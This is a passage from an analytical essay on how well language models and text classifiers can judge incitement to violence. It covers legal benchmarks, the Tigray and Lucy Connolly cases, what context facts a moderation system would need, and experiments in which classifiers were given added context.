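| GPT-o1 | .80 / .82 | .36 / 1.00 | .34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .48 / .91 | .37 / .93 | .28 / 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | .75 / .50 | .37 / .94 | .34 / .95 |
| GPT-5 mini | .73 / .14 | .29 / 1.00 | .33 / .97 |

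For the three best models, the tree raised precision from .34–.49 to .80–.86, while recall stayed above .80. With the ordinary prompts, most of the posts the models flagged were not punishable according to the labels. Von Cossel attributes this to models confusing what is offensive with what is illegal. Many models, for example, flagged Holocaust denial, which a different subsection of § 130 covers. But with the tree, GPT-5 mini missed 86 per cent of the punishable posts, because one mistaken "no" on a required element clears a post.

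A second test used 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled, and the results were weaker. GPT-4o with the tree found eight of the nine punishable posts and wrongly flagged five others, for a precision of .62. With the long prompt, it found all nine but wrongly flagged 22 others. Nine punishable posts are too few to estimate recall reliably. The 95 per cent confidence interval for eight out of nine runs from about 52 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

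### The element missing from the labels

Von Cossel's tree has a leaf for the public peace, but the study probably doesn't test whether a model can assess even this mild form of risk from text. Von Cossel took the labels from the dataset's annotations, combined according to the decision scheme of Zufall and colleagues. That scheme covers the protected group and the conduct but has no question about public order or public peace.

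The labels differ from the 2022 ones. The precision, recall and accuracy figures imply roughly 80 punishable posts among the 868, about twice the 40 that Zufall and colleagues counted in the full 1,000. Lay annotators may have been less strict than the legal expert who settled their disagreements in 2022. Von Cossel may also have used Germany's wider list of protected groups, which includes sections of the population such as refugees. A public-peace condition cannot explain the higher count, because an extra condition can only reduce the number of punishable posts.

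If the labels omit the public peace, a system that assessed it perfectly would score no higher on this benchmark and could score lower. One post in the dataset calls "German potatoes", a derogatory name for ethnic Germans, a degenerate race that should be wiped out and replaced. In von Cossel's analysis, the post calls for violence against a protected national group, which is all the 2022 scheme requires. But von Cossel concludes that the post isn't punishable, because it is not suited to disturbing the public peace. If the annotators also read it as a call for violence against a protected group, the label is "punishable" and the tree's answer counts as an error.

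Drawing on a legal commentary, von Cossel reaches that conclusion by arguing that ethnic Germans are the majority in Germany and so cannot face the systemic vulnerability and realistic threat of exclusion that the element requires. This argument combines a legal rule with a general fact about the population, so the answer would be the same however many followers the author had, and even if a mob had attacked ethnic Germans in the author's town the night before. Von Cossel presents the example as a contested borderline case, so other lawyers may disagree.

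This example can support the view that text is enough. If doctrine settles the public-peace element, a text classifier with the right notes can apply the whole offence without facts about the situation. But it would then be classifying the target group a second time, and its answer would not include an estimate of danger.

The leaf on disturbing the public peace seems to have rarely changed the outcome for posts that met the other conditions. With Mistral Large, the tree found 89 per cent of the posts labelled punishable. If the more detailed tree kept this leaf, the model must have answered "yes" to it for at least 89 per cent of these posts, because a post passes only if every required answer is "yes". The model may have answered "yes" for any call for hatred or violence against a minority, and German courts might often assume that such calls are suited to disturbing the public peace.

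### Recognising a call for violence

Models do best at identifying the call to violence itself, which is the element that matters most for incitement to violence. When Ludwig and colleagues scored each type of conduct separately, Qwen 2 with legal definitions reached a kappa of .68 on calls for violence. For incitement to hatred, neither of the two models they examined scored above .05. A call for violence has fairly recognisable wording, such as a demand to shoot or burn a named group, while people can incite hatred in many different ways.

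GermEval 2026, a research competition on German text, provides newer and larger tests. Its organisers include Zufall and Ludwig, according to the host conference's page, *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials* (KONVENS). Competitors classified tweets from a right-wing extremist network in four tasks. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that won all four.

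The violence task has six labels, which their prompt defines as follows:

- propensity: the author wants to commit violence personally
- call to violence: the author urges or incites other people to commit it
- support: the author approves of violence or of a violent event
- glorification: the author presents violence as heroic
- other: the tweet refers to violence in some other worrying way
- nothing: the tweet contains no violence-related statement

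The label for calls to violence is close to the content element of incitement. A tweet gets the label because of what its author urges, regardless of whether or when anyone is likely to obey. The tweets date from December 2014 to July 2016, so researchers could look up what happened next, but none of the labels refers to later events.

Calls to violence are also rare, even in an extremist network. The training data contained only 197 among about 16,400 tweets labelled for this task. Steigerwald and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a large language model, write 571 more and instructed it to make each one clearly reflect its category. Nearly three quarters of the calls to violence used for training were therefore synthetic, which may favour unmistakable wording over ambiguous wording.

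The winning system combined the votes of nine models. On the violence task it reached a macro-F1 of .55, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. It reached .90 on a separate task, deciding whether a tweet called for any specific action, where an invitation to a demonstration and an invitation to a riot both count. The models could usually detect that an author wanted readers to do something, but were less accurate at separating the different roles that violence played in a tweet.

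The competition's defamation task helps to explain errors of this kind, because the offences it covers have no element of likely violence. According to Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, annotators made a series of yes-or-no decisions "based solely on the text of a post", so the models had the same information as the annotators. Even so, the four open models that Gnadt and colleagues tested, each in its best setting, missed between 26 and 57 per cent of the criminal posts and flagged many lawful ones. The winning system scored a macro-F1 of .83, against .72 for Gnadt and colleagues' best entry. Missing context cannot account for all the errors in legal benchmarks, and some of them will probably disappear as models and training improve.

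### Posts that lawyers could not decide

Most of these benchmarks allow only yes or no answers from annotators. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) also let annotators label a post "unclear" if it contained hateful or ambiguous language but needed more context. Ten law students compared English posts with eleven definitions of hate speech from Canadian criminal law, four Canadian human rights codes and the policies of five social media companies. At least three students labelled each post, and the majority decided its label.

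In the first round, the students judged that 22 of 488 posts violated at least one definition and that 28 were unclear. More than half of the posts they did not clear lacked the context needed for a decision. Such posts are a small share of the total, which supports the claim that text is often enough, but they are a large share of the posts where the decision matters.

The criminal law definitions included public incitement of hatred that is likely to lead to a breach of the peace, one of the few elements in any of these benchmarks that concern risk. The students still based their labels for it on text. To obtain more violating examples, Luo and colleagues asked the students to edit harmless posts until they broke a rule, for instance by replacing a mild insult with a slur. Changing a few words was enough to turn a lawful post into a violation, although nobody had specified an audience among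 whom the peace might be breached.

GPT-4, the best model in the study, scored .93 when every post counted equally but only .41 when each of the three labels did. A much smaller model, trained on labels from GPT-4, never used the "unclear" label. It still scored .32 by the second measure, slightly above GPT-3.5, which used the label and scored .31. When undecidable posts are this rare, recognising them does little to raise a model's score on a benchmark.

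Lawyers also disagree more when they take the risk of violence seriously. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with training in criminal law, criminology and European law to judge 100 hateful English tweets under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. Average kappa was .19 for Greek law, .42 for Italian law and .43 for UK law. The experts mainly considered whether a tweet incited violence, and Korre and colleagues report that it was hard to tell without context whether the tweets could.

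Two of the three experts did not think that the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" necessarily reflected racial motives. The third also considered facts from outside the tweet, including when it appeared, the political climate and what it meant to refer to the wall on the US border with Mexico, and concluded that it was prosecutable.

### Why the prosecutors agreed

The German prosecutors' kappa of .79 is much higher than these figures, probably partly because of their expertise. The prosecutors applied one familiar statute, while Korre and colleagues' experts, one of them still a master's student, had to study the laws of three countries for the task. The students who wrote the German posts were also trying to produce incitement, so their posts may include fewer borderline cases than a sample of real tweets would.

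The prosecutors may also have taken the risk element for granted. Nobody had published the 156 posts, so strictly speaking none was punishable. A prosecutor who marked a post as punishable had to imagine it published, presumably on an open platform with a German audience. If all the prosecutors imagined similar circumstances, the public-peace element could not cause disagreement, and kappa would be high whether or not they had considered that element.

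For § 130, this shared assumption may do little harm. A company that checks public posts in Germany can assume that a post was published and had a German audience, because both are true of nearly every post it handles. The law also requires only suitability, so the assumption may be close to what a court would accept. In that setting, the prosecutors' agreement is fairly good evidence that text is enough.

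Researchers could test how far this evidence extends by telling one group of prosecutors that a post appeared in a private chat among six friends, and another group that it appeared on a town's public page the day after a crowd attacked a refugee hostel there. If both groups gave the same answers, the words would be enough under § 130 as prosecutors apply it. If the answers differed, the prosecutors' original agreement would partly reflect an audience they had assumed. Under *Brandenburg*, a lawyer given only the 156 texts would have no basis for finding any of them likely to produce imminent violence.

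## The facts a model would need about speaker, audience, place and time

Before concluding that any of those texts was likely to produce violence, a lawyer would have to know who posted it, who read it and what was happening nearby. Some people think text classifiers do badly on the risk elements because they aren't given these facts, and that a model given a description of the situation could judge the risk about as well as an informed person.

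People who take this view can accept the identical-words argument, because it applies only to a classifier that receives the same input every time. If the input also states whether a riot is going on, the same sentence can score 1 in 100,000 in a calm place and 1 in 100 during riots. But that statement has to be accurate. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time in both kinds of place. Of the 1,000 appearances in the earlier example, about 47.5 of the 50 amid riots would be correctly marked "riot", and about 47.5 of the 950 in calm places would be wrongly marked "riot". Half the posts with that mark would therefore come from calm places, so the most accurate score for such a post would be about 1 in 200, which is about ten times the text-only score but half the true risk during a riot.

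### Coded language and local conditions

Jewish Insider's *Meta defends content moderation policies* (2026) reports that Ben Good, Meta's director of content policy, said in April 2026 that modern language models can analyse context on their own. Good was talking about Holocaust denial, which is often coded or spread over a long speech. A model can learn such codes in training, but it can't learn from training whether a crowd has gathered outside a refugee hostel tonight.

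Others use "context" in Good's sense. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, discusses coded words, humour and disclaimers under the heading of contextual interpretation. One example is the juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" and "Jews" sound alike. Even this kind of context can be difficult for models. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, write that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that models rely on past language rather than on how people use words now.

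Meta's work on stolen accounts is better evidence for the missing-facts view. Meta (2026) describes an AI system that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each change looked harmless by itself, but the system could combine them because it had the account data. A similar system could in principle combine facts about a speaker and an audience, although none of the early results Meta lists concerns incitement.

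### Who holds each fact

The table lists the main facts about a post's situation. The delays are rough estimates.

| Fact | Who holds it, and in what form | Delay | Main weakness | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's authority over the audience | Platform: name, verification, past posts; local experts: knowledge of rank and influence | None for account data; hours or days for expertise | Impersonation; informal influence | Both |
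| Reach so far | Platform: views and shares | Minutes | Fake accounts; copies on other sites | Likelihood |
| Expected reach | Platform: a forecast | Minutes | Posts that spread unusually far | Likelihood |
| Medium | Platform: public page, group or private chat | None | Screenshots move between services | Mostly likelihood |
| Audience's size and location | Platform: follower lists and estimated locations | None | Wrong or hidden locations | Both |
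| Audience's grievances and capacity to act | Police, community groups and researchers: reports and surveys | Hours to months | Large gaps, which stereotypes may fill | Both |
| Recent violence nearby | Police, journalists and monitoring groups: incident reports | Hours to weeks | Blackouts and planted reports | Both |
| Rumours nearby | Platform: posts; police and fact-checkers: corrections | Minutes for rumours; hours or days for corrections | Unclear how many people believe them | Both |
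| Event at a set time | Organisers, councils and courts: calendars | Usually known in advance | Cancellations; unplanned gatherings | Mostly imminence |

A social media company holds much of the data on speakers and reach, but it depends on other people for most of what it knows about a place. The facts it gets fastest are often the least useful for judging whether anyone is ready to act.

### A speaker with an army

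On 5 November 2021, during the civil war in Ethiopia, the Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau posted a message in Amharic on its official Facebook page. The bureau was a ministry of the Tigray regional government, whose ruling party was fighting the federal government. The message urged the national army to "turn its gun" on the group around Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed and warned that soldiers who refused to surrender would die.

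Ten users reported the post and Meta's automated systems flagged it, according to the Oversight Board's *Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau* (2022). Two Amharic-speaking reviewers then decided it broke no rules. Meta had opened a temporary crisis centre for Ethiopia the day before the post appeared. The centre sent the post to policy and subject experts, and Meta removed it after about two days.

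The Oversight Board agreed with the removal and used the six Rabat factors to explain why. Under the speaker factor, it noted that the ministry had the authority to direct the Tigrayan armed forces. A bystander who says that soldiers will die unless they surrender could be making a grim prediction, but a body that can direct an army is making a threat it can carry out. The speaker's status therefore affects the meaning of the words as well as the likelihood of violence. It also affects imminence, because troops can act on an order without first being persuaded.

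The case does not isolate the effect of the speaker's status. The Board thought the post broke a clear rule, so the two reviewers may have misapplied the rule, and the page's name and verification badge were visible to anyone. The Board cited the advance of Tigrayan forces, the state of emergency and the prime minister's call for civilians to take up arms when it assessed likelihood and imminence, but it did not estimate how likely anyone was to act because of the post. The speaker's status was also a reason against removal, since Meta had to consider that official speech might be newsworthy and might warn people of coming violence.

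Newer systems could repeat mistakes like the reviewers'. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* (The Decoder, citing the Financial Times) reports that language models replaced about half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025, and that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers made those decisions without facts about the situation, a model trained on them would probably not learn to use such facts when it received them.

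Data on speakers can also be false. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board told Meta to remove an AI-generated video that imitated a local politician and contained hate speech against refugees. A model should therefore receive both the identity of the apparent speaker and the account that posted the video.

### Reach in *Lucy Connolly v R*

On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three children at a dance class in Southport, England, and a false rumour spread online that the killer was an illegal immigrant. At 8.30 that evening Lucy Connolly, a childminder with about 9,000 followers on X, demanded mass deportation and told readers to set fire to hotels full of "the bastards", adding "for all I care". She deleted the post just over three and a half hours later. It received 310,000 views and 940 reposts, according to the Court of Appeal's *Lucy Connolly v R*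 (2025).

A model assessing the post at 8.30 would have had the follower count but not the view count, which ended up about 34 times as high. The Tigray post came from a page with about 260,000 followers and received slightly more than 300,000 views and fewer than 1,000 shares. The two posts reached audiences of similar size, although the Tigray page had about 29 times as many followers as the other account.

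A simple model shows why this matters for likelihood. Suppose that each view has an independent chance *q* of leading to an attack. The chance of at least one attack after *n* views is then:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each viewer has a one-in-a-million chance, *q*, of acting on a post, the chance that at least one does is about 0.9 per cent at 9,000 views and about 27 per cent at 310,000. The value of *q* is invented, and real viewers are not independent, because people join attacks that others have started. Most viewers would also be nowhere near a hotel housing asylum seekers.

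A platform can update its estimate as the views come in, but by then many people have seen the post. Forecasts could help, and Meta (2023) said it was working on tools to better predict the spread of harmful content. The company can also limit a post's spread somewhat by not recommending it while someone checks it. Even how long a post was online may become known only later. According to Crimeline's *Lucy Connolly, Sentencing Remarks 17 October 2024* (2024), the police had to make enquiries to find out how long Connolly's post was online, because she had deleted her account before her arrest.

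The Connolly case is weaker evidence about likelihood than its facts suggest. Section 19(1) of the Public Order Act 1986 makes it an offence to publish or distribute threatening, abusive or insulting written material to the public or a section of it, if the speaker intends to stir up racial hatred or if racial hatred is likely to be stirred up in the circumstances. Neither alternative requires likely or imminent violence. The charge included both alternatives, but the prosecution relied on intent from the outset and Connolly pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide what her post was likely to cause.

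At sentencing, the judge counted the post's wide dissemination towards the harm and treated its timing, in a "particularly sensitive social climate", as an aggravating factor. Connolly received 31 months in prison. On appeal, her lawyer argued that a close reading of the post showed only anger. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the words were "on their face" an incitement to serious violence. The court could therefore judge the content from the text, while the timing and reach affected how serious the offence was.

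### What a company would have to learn about readers

Follower lists and estimated locations show roughly how many readers live near a possible target, but not who is angry, owns a weapon or would join a crowd. UNHCR suggests asking whether the audience would probably believe and repeat a message, and whether migration is an issue in any upcoming elections. Citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, it also notes that it is uncertain which metrics to use for the likelihood of harm from online information.

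To collect these facts, a company would have to profile large numbers of people who have posted nothing illegal. The Connolly case shows how intrusive this could become. After Connolly's arrest, investigators found a WhatsApp message to a friend and other posts about migrants, and the court considered a psychiatric report written after the death of her young son. The court used this material to sentence someone who had pleaded guilty, whereas a moderation system would need similar material on speakers and readers before anyone had accused them of anything.

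The profile might also be inconclusive. A month before the killings, Connolly had condemned people who teach their children hate and racism. Four days before the killings, she had responded to a video of a black man with a disparaging comment about Somalis. A model given both posts could use either as evidence of what she was likely to do.

A shortcut is to infer how dangerous people are from their religion, ethnicity or neighbourhood. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks*, a summary of a panel discussion, describes the misclassification of Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem as a terrorist organisation. The panellists also said that platforms over-moderated Arabic content but gave too little attention to hate speech in Hebrew because they lacked suitable classifiers. If a model's data on past violations came from such a system, Arabic speakers would look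 more dangerous partly because the company had checked them more closely.

Association with a violent movement can still be relevant. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it will remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when the content also has signs of a threat. Under this rule, a group's reputation can count against a post, but some of the evidence must come from the post itself.

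### News, rumours and events

Recent violence is probably the most useful fact about a place, because it shows that some people there are willing to act. But reports of it may not exist when a model makes its assessment. During the 2020–2022 conflict, Tigray was under a siege and a communications blackout, which EEPA's *The Impact of the Siege and Communication Blackout in Tigray* (2024) examines. The advocacy group Omna Tigray says in *Telecommunications and Internet Blackout in Ethiopia's Tigray Region* that the blackout made it incredibly difficult for journalists and aid organisations to confirm abuses. A model that searched the news and found few incidents could have wrongly classified the region as calm.

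The problem is worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for models to learn from. Meta says its newer systems work in the languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Better language skills would help a model understand local reports, but only if people had been able to publish them.

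Other reports are fabricated. Meta disrupted a covert Russian network that presented AI-generated content as grassroots news in sub-Saharan Africa. The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war* describes an AI-made video that falsely showed extensive damage to buildings in Haifa during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. If a model retrieved such material as news, whoever planted it could raise a whole region's risk score and get lawful posts removed there.

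A rumour's falsehood can also add to the danger. The claim about the Southport killer was untrue, and the prosecution blamed false information on X for the disorder that followed. A context record should therefore state separately whether a rumour is circulating and whether it is true. A model that discarded false claims would lose one of the best warning signs. Corrections may also come too late to calm anyone. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports the Board's concern about delays in Meta's crowd-written notes on misleading posts.

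A model that relies on recent violence can also miss the danger before the first riot, as the Southport case shows. Connolly posted at 8.30 on the evening of the killings, and the prosecution's list of disorder began the next day, 30 July. A model would have had to infer the danger from the killings and the rumour. The sentencing judge thought Connolly could do this, as he said she knew how volatile the situation was.

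Scheduled events such as elections, court hearings, marches and football matches are easier to find because their dates are published, and they bring people together at a known place and time. Knowing the schedule helps most in assessing imminence when a post includes a phrase like "at the match" or "after the verdict" but no specific time.

### One post with its context record

An invented post reads, "Everyone to the old mill at eight. Time we cleared them out." It gives a place and a time but does not identify "them" or mention violence. A model might receive the post at 6.20 pm on a Saturday with the following record.

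| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time posted | 6 pm today | Platform |
| Speaker | Runs a residents' page; about 150 people came to each of two protests the speaker called this year | Page history, local newspaper |
| Audience | 4,000 followers, about 2,500 of them in or near the town | Platform estimate |
| Grievances and capacity | Anger that the mill houses 40 asylum seekers; many followers can walk there; weapons unknown | Local reporter, last week |
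| Reach so far | 600 views and 15 shares in 20 minutes | Platform |
| Expected reach | 3,000 to 8,000 views by 8 pm | Platform forecast |
| Recent violence | People broke windows at the mill last night | Police, this morning |
| Rumours | Posts say a resident of the mill attacked a child; police say this is false | Platform; police, 2 pm |
| Scheduled event | A football match 500 metres away ends at 7.45 pm | Club website |
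| Medium | Public page with open comments | Platform |

An informed person with this record would probably consider violence fairly likely and less than two hours away. The next table changes one field at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Change | Likelihood | Imminence |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a stranger with a new account | Falls sharply | Little change |
| Nearly all followers live 300 km away | Falls sharply | Later, as few could arrive by eight |
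| Police have blocked every road to the mill | Falls | Later, if people wait for the police to leave |
| Only eight people have seen the post | Falls | Little change |
| The forecast is 200,000 views by 8 pm | Rises, though most new readers live elsewhere | Little change |
| The town has had no violence for ten years | Falls | Little change |
| No rumour is circulating | Falls somewhat | Possibly later, as people feel less urgency |
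| The match is next Saturday | Falls somewhat | Possibly later, with no crowd nearby tonight |
| The speaker posted at 9 pm, so "eight" means tomorrow | Falls somewhat, as police have time to prepare | Later, about 11 hours away if "eight" means the morning and 23 if it means the evening |
| The post is in a private chat among six friends | Unclear: fewer people, but closer ties | Little change |

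Most of the changes affect likelihood more than imminence, because the post already gives a time. If it said only "Time we cleared them out", the match and the previous night's damage would be the main clues to when people might act.

A company could test a model with records like these. If replacing the speaker with a stranger left the score unchanged, the model would probably not be using the record. The company could also add the followers' religion and change only that. If the score changed, the model would be treating a group's reputation as evidence. The record should also keep "weapons unknown", since a model might otherwise score the post as if nobody were armed or invent an answer. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites advice on the similar problem of how to enable contextual analysis while preventing bias and invented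 output.

### What moderation systems retrieve

Software could assemble part of such a record. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) built a hate speech classifier that retrieves passages from a written policy. It flagged 333 of 354 hateful test posts about Trump voters when the policy listed them as a protected group. After the researchers took Trump voters off the list, it cleared 447 of all 460 test posts about them (the 354 hateful posts and 106 that had never counted as hateful).

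This result supports part of the missing-facts view, because the model changed its answers when the information in its prompt changed. The models that Ludwig and colleagues tested often failed to do this with section numbers. But Willats and colleagues changed a rule, not a fact about a place or an audience, so the model did not have to work out what the new information implied about anyone's behaviour.

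Other systems supply different background. *CHAIRO* (2026) gives its model similar cases and rules drawn from them. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes earlier systems that add Wikipedia descriptions of the people and places a post names. An encyclopedia entry can include the fact that a town has a large refugee hostel, but it is unlikely to include an attack on the hostel last night.

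*Counter with Evidence!* (2026) comes closer to using current information. Its system writes replies to hate speech and searches the web when a post involves misinformation, a stereotype or a conspiracy theory. The search provides facts to rebut the claim, so it would not normally show whether people nearby believe the claim or plan to act on it. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) avoids web searches because they may bring in misinformation, and relies on documents from the United Nations and the European Union. Those documents are more reliable but would not cover a riot that started an hour ago.

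None of these systems retrieves local news or account data to assess incitement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of the social network Bluesky, leaves out even replies, links and platform metadata, so its models assess each post in isolation. Companies may have private systems that use more context. The Oversight Board has had confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system, but the Board's call for comments does not list the facts the system receives about a possible call to violence.

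Meta has described a slower way to add local knowledge, in which its crisis centres collect training data so that classifiers can learn the "regional and situational nuances" of a conflict. A classifier trained this way may learn new slurs and the names of armed groups, but its knowledge of local tensions goes out of date as the conflict changes, and someone has to retrain it. A moderator could add an attack to a context record as soon as the police confirmed it.

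## Experiments that give classifiers added context

A context record is worth assembling only if it improves the model's judgments. Researchers have tested added context many times on abusive language, usually by comparing a classifier that receives only a post with one that also receives something else. Most of these experiments add conversational context, which is text around the post, such as the comment it answers, the rest of the thread or the title of an article. Such text mainly helps a reader work out what the words mean, rather than whether anyone will act on them.

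### Threads and titles, 2017 to 2023

In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues asked two groups of crowd-workers to label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The share labelled toxic rose from 4.4 per cent without context to 6.4 per cent with it. The groups' labels differed on 13 comments, of which nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it.

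Adding the previous comment did not clearly improve the classifiers. Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected labels for another 20,000 comments, half of them labelled with context, and compared classifiers that did or did not receive the previous comment. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would reach 50 per cent. BERT, a language model from Google, reached 73.5 or 75.9 per cent without the previous comment, depending on its training labels, and between 73.3 and 74.6 per cent with it. Perspective, Google's toxicity detection tool, rose from 79.3 to 81.9 per cent with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 1.5 per cent of the test comments were toxic, or about 30 in each test set of 2,000, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

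On Twitter, context had the opposite effect on people. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd-workers from the same pool label 8,018 tweets twice, about three months apart. The workers labelled 18 per cent of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10 per cent when they also saw the preceding tweets. Much of the difference came from swearing, which looked like abuse in a single tweet but often turned out to be banter between friends. One earlier tweet reduced the number of tweets labelled abusive by 42 per cent, and six or more reduced it by 56 per cent.

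*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reviewed both studies and concluded that context had not helped the classifiers and had sometimes made them worse. The Twitter result is hard to interpret because Menini and colleagues changed the input and the correct answers together. They tested classifiers that received context against labels made with context, and the others against labels made without it. Fewer tweets were also labeled abusive when the labels were made with context, which usually makes a high F1 harder to reach.

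Anuchitanukul and colleagues then looked at the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed. One of the researchers judged that context had been necessary in 55 per cent of cases. In 31 per cent the workers had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and the remaining 14 per cent were unclear even in context. After removing the unclear tweets and correcting some labels, the researchers tested all their classifiers against the labels made with context. F1 rose from .403 for the tweet alone to .413 with the best way of adding the thread. Joining the thread and the tweet into one text lowered it to .383.

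They found a much larger gain on the posts in the Contextual Abuse Dataset that annotators needed context to judge. F1 rose from .562 to .681 on those posts, compared with .511 to .525 on the whole dataset. All of those posts are toxic, so false alarms are impossible, and the two scores imply that recall rose from 39 to 52 per cent. A classifier that simply flagged more posts would also improve on this set. But the classifier given context also did slightly better on the whole dataset, where false alarms lower the score, so at least part of the gain is probably real.

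Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, reached a similar conclusion with 10,000 comments from news sites. They give the example of "Keep the hell out", which seems hostile unless the reader knows that the previous comment asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. For 94.7 per cent of posts, the toxic-or-not label stayed the same when annotators could see the previous comment. Adding that comment to Perspective's input clearly reduced its error only on posts where seeing it had changed the share of annotators who found the post toxic by at least 20 percentage points.

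*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* summarises other studies from this period that report clearer gains. In 2017 Gao and Huang gained 5 F1 points by adding usernames and article titles. Their data came from only ten Fox News articles, so the classifier may partly have learned which articles and users attracted hateful comments. In 2022 Markov and Daelemans gained 6 points in identifying the target of hate speech by adding previous replies on Facebook. In 2023 Pérez and colleagues added news article titles and earlier comments, and gained 2 points on deciding whether a comment was hateful and 6 on sorting hate speech into categories. These overall figures do not show whether context helped with calls to violence, the category closest to incitement.

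### Newer experiments with the parent post

*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested whether classifiers judge a reply better when they also see the post it answers, using 7,388 such pairs in English and Danish. Each classifier decided whether the reply was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with the parent post. Adding the parent post raised the best model's average F1 from 81.6 to 82 per cent, but its score on hate speech alone stayed at 86 per cent. Two other models improved by 0.3 points on average, and a fourth got worse by 2 points.

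Context should help most on the agreement task, because nobody can reliably tell whether a reply agrees with a post without reading the post. Yet adding the post raised the best model's score only from .71 to .72. The stance is clear from some replies alone ("exactly", "nonsense"), which partly explains the high starting score, but the models evidently made little use of the parent post even when the question was about it. The unchanged hate score is therefore weak evidence that context doesn't matter for hate speech. The researchers also chose fairly small models because they are inexpensive to run on local machines, and a large language model might use the parent post better.

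*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains, but its figures do not show that the conversation caused them. The researchers classified 153,144 Twitter replies as abusive or not. Besides the words of the reply and the parent tweet, they used statistics about both texts, sentiment scores, the parent tweet's retweets and likes, and details of the account that posted it. The table gives F1 for the four types of classifier.

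| Input | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Random forest | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the reply only | .74 | .75 | .84 | .70 |
| Words of the reply and the parent tweet | .65 | .69 | .73 | .70 |
| Both texts plus all other features | .81 | .82 | .85 | .80 |
| Account details only | .32 | .34 | .17 | not tested |

Adding the text of the parent tweet lowered F1 for three classifiers and left the fourth unchanged. The gains appeared only with the other features. Some of the most important of those features, such as the reply's length and how negative it sounded, described the reply itself, so a classifier could use them without any information about the conversation.

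Another problem is that the labels came from Perspective, which Pavlopoulos and colleagues class as a tool that ignores context. People checked only whether the labels seemed reasonable. If Perspective scored each reply alone, the parent tweet could not have affected which label counted as correct.

The account details included follower counts, which are the closest thing in these experiments to data on an account's audience. The accounts belonged to the people receiving the replies, though, so their follower counts could help show who attracts abuse but not how many people an abusive speaker can reach. When Alharthi and colleagues added the account details to all the other features, F1 rose by .01 or .02 for three classifiers and fell by .02 for BERT.

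### Video descriptions and background knowledge

Added context produced the largest consistent gains on comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, collected 4,500 comments on 15 YouTube and TikTok videos and labelled them by hand. They had four language models classify each comment as toxic or not, first from the comment alone and then from the comment plus a short description of the video and the people in it.

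| Model | F1 without description | F1 with description | Extra toxic comments found | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .723 | .794 | 331 | 135 |
| GPT-4.1 | .719 | .797 | 254 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .714 | .819 | 418 | 104 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .665 | .738 | 252 | 82 |

A longer prompt might make a model flag more comments of every kind, both toxic and harmless. This may explain part of GPT-3.5's gain, but it explains little of GPT-4.1's, because that model found 254 more toxic comments with only 19 more false alarms. A third test with a description of the wrong video would have separated the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of relevant context. The two researchers wrote the descriptions and labelled the comments themselves, so the descriptions may have emphasised whatever guided their labelling. A company would have to produce descriptions automatically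 for millions of videos, and those would probably be less suitable.

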